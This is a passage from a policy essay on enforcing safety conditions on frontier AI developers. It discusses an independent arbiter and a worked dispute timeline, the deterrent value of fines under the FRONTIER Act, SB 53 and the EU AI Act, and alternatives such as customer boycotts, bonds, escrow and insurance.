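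The arbiter should accept the authority's interpretation of a condition if it is reasonable and the authority published it before the developer acted. Otherwise the arbiter should interpret the condition itself. This gives the authority a reason to explain its conditions early, and the developer can't lose because of a definition the authority introduced during the case.

### The 1,000-user case

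In the running example, suppose the developer says both that its model passed the safety test and that the 4,000 users above the limit were defending computer systems in an emergency. With this arbiter, the case might go as follows:

- Day 0. The authority orders the developer to go back to 1,000 users immediately.
- Day 2. The developer challenges the order.
- Day 7. The arbiter rules only on what happens for now. The developer has shown that 600 of the extra users work for hospitals under attack, so they keep their access, and the other 3,400 lose it.
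- Day 10. The developer hands over the model and its logs, and the 45 days begin.
- Day 30. The technical members report that there were 5,000 separate people and that the model refused 94 of 100 dangerous requests. Both sides accept this.
- Day 40. The lawyers argue about "reliably refuse". In January the authority had published guidance that this means at least 95, so the arbiter accepts that reading and finds that the model failed.
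- Day 55. The arbiter rules that the emergency exception covers the 600 but that serving the other 3,400 was a breach.
- Day 85. This is the last day to appeal. The limit stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

If the authority hadn't published its guidance, the arbiter could have decided that 94 was reliable enough, and the developer would have won. Either way, the next developer would know what the words meant. The authority would still need a separate procedure to collect a fine, possibly with a jury.

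Fifty-five days is much shorter than either of Anthropic's lawsuits, but it is still a long time in AI. The ruling on day 7 would probably matter most to the developer's business, and the arbiter would have to make it with the least evidence.

### Cost, expertise and conflicts

Suppose the arbiter costs $20 million a year. If restricting a compliant model costs $50 million a day, as in the earlier example, the arbiter would pay for itself by shortening one mistaken restriction a year by about ten hours. A bigger worry is that it might hear only two or three cases a year, and its members' knowledge of the technology could become outdated. They could also settle smaller disputes, such as whether a developer has blacked out too much of an audit report or whether an auditor should lose its licence.

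The scarcity of expertise is a stronger objection. AI companies pay far more than governments, and the few people who understand the newest models mostly work on them. But the arbiter doesn't need people who can build a frontier model, because checking whether someone ran a test properly requires experience in measurement and security, which is more common. The arbiter could hire a specialist for a single case that raises unusual questions.

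The hardest problem is finding experts without conflicts of interest. Many have worked for a developer and still own its shares, and a university laboratory may depend on a company's money or computing power. An expert with shares in OpenAI also has a reason to rule against Anthropic, because the two companies compete. A ban on everyone who has ever worked for a developer might leave almost nobody qualified to serve.

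A more realistic rule would require members to sell their shares, stay out of cases involving a recent employer, and wait two years before joining a developer or the authority. Some bias would remain, but by Vermeule's argument the panel should be compared with the alternatives, and even with some old connections it would be more independent than the developer or the authority. Drawing members by lot would also stop either side from choosing a friendly panel.

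### What current proposals provide

None of the main US proposals appears to create a specialised arbiter of this kind. They stop at different points:

- An auditor. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors but doesn't say who decides if a company rejects their findings. The voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe have the same limit.
- An agency. Smith wants a licensing body with technical staff, enough money and the power to react quickly, but doesn't name anyone to hear a developer that denies a breach. ControlAI also leaves the decision to the regulator.
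- A general court. Anthropic's draft bill sends the government to a federal judge before it can halt a model. California's SB 53 relies on a lawsuit by the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act let officials decide first and allow a court challenge later.

The "staged release board" that researchers proposed in 2021 would have been neutral but would not have ruled on breaches.

The FRONTIER Act would need the smallest change. Congress could give the bill's hearings on emergency orders to a panel outside the Commerce Department and make the Secretary follow the panel's rulings.

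## Making a ruling effective: fines, deposits and refusal to deal

Even a clear ruling from an independent arbiter may not change what developers do if breaking a condition pays better than keeping it. Let G be what a developer gains from a breach, F the fine, and q the probability that it ends up paying. A developer that cares only about money will comply if

qF > G

The probability q that a breach leads to a fine is often small, because someone has to notice the breach, an official has to act on it, and an adjudicator has to agree. If the chances of these three steps are 60%, 50% and 70%, then q is 21%. To deter a breach worth $300 million to the developer, the fine would have to exceed about $1.4 billion.

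Vague wording makes matters worse. Let w be the probability that the adjudicator wrongly fines a developer that complied. Compliance then has an expected cost of wF, so the condition becomes

(q − w)F > G

If w is 6%, the fine must exceed $2 billion. If the condition is so vague that a compliant developer is as likely to lose as one that broke it, then q equals w and no fine is large enough.

### What the maximum fines amount to

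In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That is about $192 million a day. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure, but it is a useful indication of a large developer's revenue.

The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act caps fines for breaking a safety framework at $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A fine of $1 million a day is about 0.5% of the large developer's daily revenue. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

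The figures in the table are for a single hypothetical breach that lasts 30 days and earns this developer an extra $10 million of profit a day, or $300 million in total.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer needs to earn it | Chance of paying that would deter the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 7.5 minutes | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking a safety framework | $30 million | Under 4 hours | None is high enough |
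| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | About 1.6 days | Even certainty only cancels the gain |
| EU AI Act | $2.1 billion | 11 days | Above about 14% |

Only the EU's fine rises with the developer's size. A company that just qualifies as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, with $50 million of revenue over three years, takes in about $46,000 a day, so a $1 million fine equals about 22 days of its revenue. The same cap could ruin a small developer but have little effect on a big one.

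The American totals could be higher than the table suggests. A developer that skipped ten required tests might have committed ten violations. If it published a model's weights, a court would have to decide whether the violation lasted one day or continues for as long as people can download the file. The bill doesn't settle this, and a continuing violation could raise the maximum from $1 million to $365 million over a year.

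The bill's other sanctions probably matter more than its fines. The attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction, and judges can impose escalating fines or jail on anyone who defies one. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. That could deter a chief executive whose company can treat fines of $10 million a day as a business expense. The threat of prison is weaker in a real dispute over wording, because an executive who honestly misread an order may not have violated it wilfully.

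The FRONTIER Act also affects q by letting several parties start a case. An independent verification organisation (IVO) could refer violations of the verification rules to the US attorney general and to states that have opted in, and those states could sue for the same penalties. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer might therefore be able to block the states' cases by suing and settling cheaply.

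### Suspensions that nobody dares to use

Suspension costs a developer far more than any of these fines. A developer with $70 billion in annual sales would lose about $5.8 billion if all its products were taken offline for 30 days. But a suspension would also cut off hospitals, banks and government offices that had built their work around its models, and the developer knows that officials will hesitate to order one. If it puts the chance of a full suspension at 2%, its expected loss is about $115 million, less than the $300 million it would gain from the breach.

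Prosecutors have had this problem with accounting firms. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed, leaving four large accounting firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Later that year KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. The Justice Department deferred the prosecution in return for $456 million and an outside monitor, and the attorney general acknowledged that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent employees and even the national economy. That was a sensible reason for leniency, but the remaining firms also learned from it that they were hard to replace.

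A penalty that spares existing customers is easier to use. After staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it fixed its controls. Customers kept their accounts, and the limit lasted seven years. An AI authority could similarly stop a developer from adding customers or releasing its next model. If a freeze would cost the developer $1 billion and the developer thought it had a 50% chance of facing one, its expected loss would be $500 million. The freeze would deter the breach better than the harsher penalty, which the developer wouldn't expect the authority to use.

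### Judges who could not punish

An arbiter with no power to fine or suspend anyone can still hurt a developer if other people refuse to deal with the developer because of its rulings. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how this could have worked at the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who sold bad cloth might be back in Italy, out of the judge's reach, before the buyer discovered the problem. The two might never meet again, so the buyer couldn't punish him by refusing to trade with him either.

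In the model, each deal goes as follows:

1. Each trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can complain to the judge, at some expense, but only if he made the inquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any judgment that he hasn't paid.

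Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment against them, so a cheat will pay damages voluntarily if they cost him less than losing his future trade. The rule in step 3 also gives everyone a selfish reason to check their partners, which keeps the system working.

The award must be large enough to cancel the profit from cheating and make complaining worthwhile. But if it is too large, the cheat will leave without paying. Victims who expect this won't complain, so the judge will never hear about the cheating.

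In one of the paper's numerical examples, an honest deal brings each trader 1, cheating an honest partner brings 7, and an inquiry costs a third. An honest trader therefore clears two-thirds on each deal. The example uses a discount factor of 0.9, which means that income one deal later is worth 90% of the same income now. All his future deals together are then worth

2/3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2/3 × 9 = 6

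The cheat would give up to 6 to stay in business, which is exactly the extra amount he made by cheating, so the judge can only just deter him. If the cheat cared any less about the future, no award would deter him.

The judge may be dishonest too. He could threaten to report a false unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect more demands. When a trader refuses, the judge gains nothing and loses his fee. The paper finds it harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real judgment, since both of them profit. This second kind of bribery is also the more likely problem with an auditor whom the developer pays.

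The history behind the model is doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts at the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that a merchant caught cheating at the fairs could be locked up. The model still shows that, under its assumptions, a record of unpaid judgments could support honest trade, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants kept trade honest without help from the state.

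### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

The merchant judge's job is easier because the model assumes that everyone agrees on what cheating is. Hadfield and Weingast drop that assumption in *What is Law?*. In their model, a seller has two buyers, each with a private view of what counts as bad performance. The seller can sometimes save money by performing in a way that one of them considers wrongful. It won't be deterred unless both stop buying for a while. Doing so also hurts the buyers, and neither knows what the other considers wrongful.

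Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, but can't punish anyone. If both buyers boycott the seller whenever the institution would call the seller's conduct wrongful, the seller can predict the boycott and avoids such conduct. A buyer joins even when only the other suffered, because if she didn't, the other buyer and the seller would conclude that she no longer found the classifications useful. The boycotts would then end, and she would lose her own protection. This works only if each buyer agrees with the institution often enough and believes that the other does too.

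The institution's rulings therefore have to be public, fairly stable and general enough for people to predict the next one. The institution also needs to give a single answer. If the FRONTIER Act's annual auditor and its IVO disagreed, some customers would believe the auditor and others the IVO, and the developer could quote whichever report it preferred. Under the White House Accord, companies can keep their audits private, which prevents customers from acting together on the findings.

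A less attractive feature of the model is that the classifications need to satisfy only the people whose boycott is necessary. If a developer fears losing only its ten largest customers, a private arbiter could keep the system going by protecting those ten and ignoring the owners of computers that the developer's AI might attack.

A simple example shows how much a trusted ruling can add. Suppose a developer gains $300 million once by breaking a promise, and loses $40 million in every later period if all its customers and suppliers withdraw. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost income is worth

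40 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 40 × 9 = 360

so the developer keeps its promise. But if only a share s of its partners agree that there was a breach and withdraw, it loses 360s. It complies only if

360s ≥ 300

which means that s must be at least 83%.

A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could easily leave opinion evenly divided. If s is 50%, the developer loses $180 million but still comes out $120 million ahead. If a trusted arbiter's ruling raised s to 90%, the loss would be $324 million and the breach would no longer be profitable, even though the arbiter can't fine anyone. A fine would add to the loss from withdrawals. If a $30 million fine, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for 30 days of one violation, were certain to be imposed, it would do little by itself but would reduce the share needed to make the breach unprofitable from 83% to 75%.

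### When partners don't withdraw

The 83% figure is based on partners leaving for good. If they all left but came back after 17 periods, the developer would lose slightly less than $300 million, so the breach would be profitable. The result also depends on how much the developer cares about the future. With a discount factor of 0.8, even permanent withdrawal by every partner would cost it only $160 million. A developer that expects to win a decisive lead this year may discount the future roughly this heavily.

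Partners who agree that there was a breach may still be unable to leave. A company that has built its software around one model might need months to switch, and only a few developers offer comparable models. If half of the convinced partners stay, then s, the share that stops dealing with the developer, is only 50% even after a unanimous verdict. Each customer can also stay and hope that the others will boycott the developer.

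Suppliers have similar reasons to stay. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and also owns part of it, so cutting Anthropic off would hurt Amazon twice. (Amazon did report a weakness in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but reporting a weakness costs much less than losing a customer.)

Rivals are the least reliable enforcers. They gain customers if a boycott succeeds, so outsiders will discount their accusations. A rival that plans to break the same promise soon would rather keep quiet. Rivals that organise a boycott together may break antitrust law. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and set up its own tribunal to decide what counted as a copy. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, partly because it was acting as a private government with its own courts. Customers face less antitrust risk if they each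 read a public ruling and decide separately whether to stop buying.

Refusal to deal also works just as well against a developer that has broken no licence condition or promise. The Pentagon, for example, excluded Anthropic over contract terms rather than a broken promise.

A statute can force some partners to withdraw. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knows about it and helps the developer do what it forbids. A cloud company that knowingly kept hosting a suspended model could owe up to $10 million a day. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

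### Money posted in advance

Partners have less to do if the developer has already deposited the money. The FRONTIER Act's July text, SB 53 and the Accord don't require a deposit, so the examples come from other industries.

Many builders must provide a performance bond, in which a bank or insurer promises to pay the customer if the builder fails to finish the job. American coal companies must generally post a bond before they get a mining permit, and the state uses it to restore the land if the company doesn't. Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay from their own funds. Several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, leaving regulators with little more than that promise. Someone other than the AI developer should likewise hold the developer's deposit.

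A bond helps mainly by ensuring that a developer can pay and sparing the authority a long attempt to collect. It doesn't make anyone more likely to notice a breach. It also ties up money, which is harder for a small developer. If capital costs 8% a year, a cash deposit of $500 million costs $40 million a year even if there is no breach.

The terms must name whoever can trigger payment, and there are three obvious candidates:

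- The authority. Some construction guarantees pay as soon as the customer demands it, and the builder has to sue to get the money back. This is fast, but it invites unjustified demands.
- An auditor. This adds some independence, but a developer that chooses its own auditor would have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient one.
- An arbiter. Payment waits for a ruling, which in the 1,000-user case would take 55 days.

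A wrong payment does less damage than a wrong shutdown, because the authority can return the money with interest. This is a good reason to let the authority trigger small payments immediately and make large ones wait for the arbiter. A deposit could also give the government the early leverage that Fathom found missing from the FRONTIER Act. The developer would lose part of its deposit if it missed the deadline for a correction, unless the arbiter found the correction unnecessary.

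Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds money until an agreed event, could remove the reward for prolonging a dispute. In the 1,000-user case, the developer could keep serving the other 4,000 people if that seemed safe enough, but their payments would go to the escrow agent. The developer would receive the money if the arbiter found no breach and forfeit it otherwise.

This also makes smaller fines effective. Once a case has started, somebody has already noticed the breach, so q is simply the chance of losing. If the developer loses its gain as well as paying the fine, it is deterred when

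q(F + G) > G, or F > G(1 − q)/q

If a breach would earn a developer $300 million and has a 50% chance of being penalised, the fine must exceed $300 million to deter it, provided the developer also forfeits what it earned. If the developer keeps the money, the fine must exceed $600 million. Escrow can't help once a developer has published a model's weights.

### Insurance conditions

An insurer can also require a developer to keep its promises by making them conditions of cover. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the FRONTIER Act would help a market for this insurance develop. Insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and an IVO's assessment could give them one. The idea is similar to that of *What is Law?*, which Hadfield co-wrote, because many separate companies would act on one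 public judgment. But Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs, and the bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance.

In the nineteenth century, American companies that insured steam boilers sent their own inspectors to check the boilers, because an explosion would cost the insurer money. An AI insurer could similarly charge more for a model that had failed a test, or refuse to cover its release.

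After an accident, the insurer saves money by finding that the developer broke a condition, even a trivial one. Under English law before 2016, an insurer could often refuse a claim because the customer had broken a strict promise in the policy, even if the breach had nothing to do with the loss. Parliament changed this in the Insurance Act 2015, so that an insurer generally can't rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. An AI developer's insurance policy would need a similar rule and an arbiter to apply it, since the insurer would otherwise judge its own case.

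Even a justified refusal can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If an insurer rightly refuses to pay because a developer skipped a test, and the developer is bankrupt, the victims may get nothing. Compulsory car insurance often deals with this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and letting it recover the money from the driver.

No insurer could cover the largest AI disasters alone. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator pays into a shared fund up to a fixed limit. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care whether its rivals were breaking their conditions. But developers would also all benefit from an arbiter who rarely found that an accident had happened, so they shouldn't appoint the arbiter.
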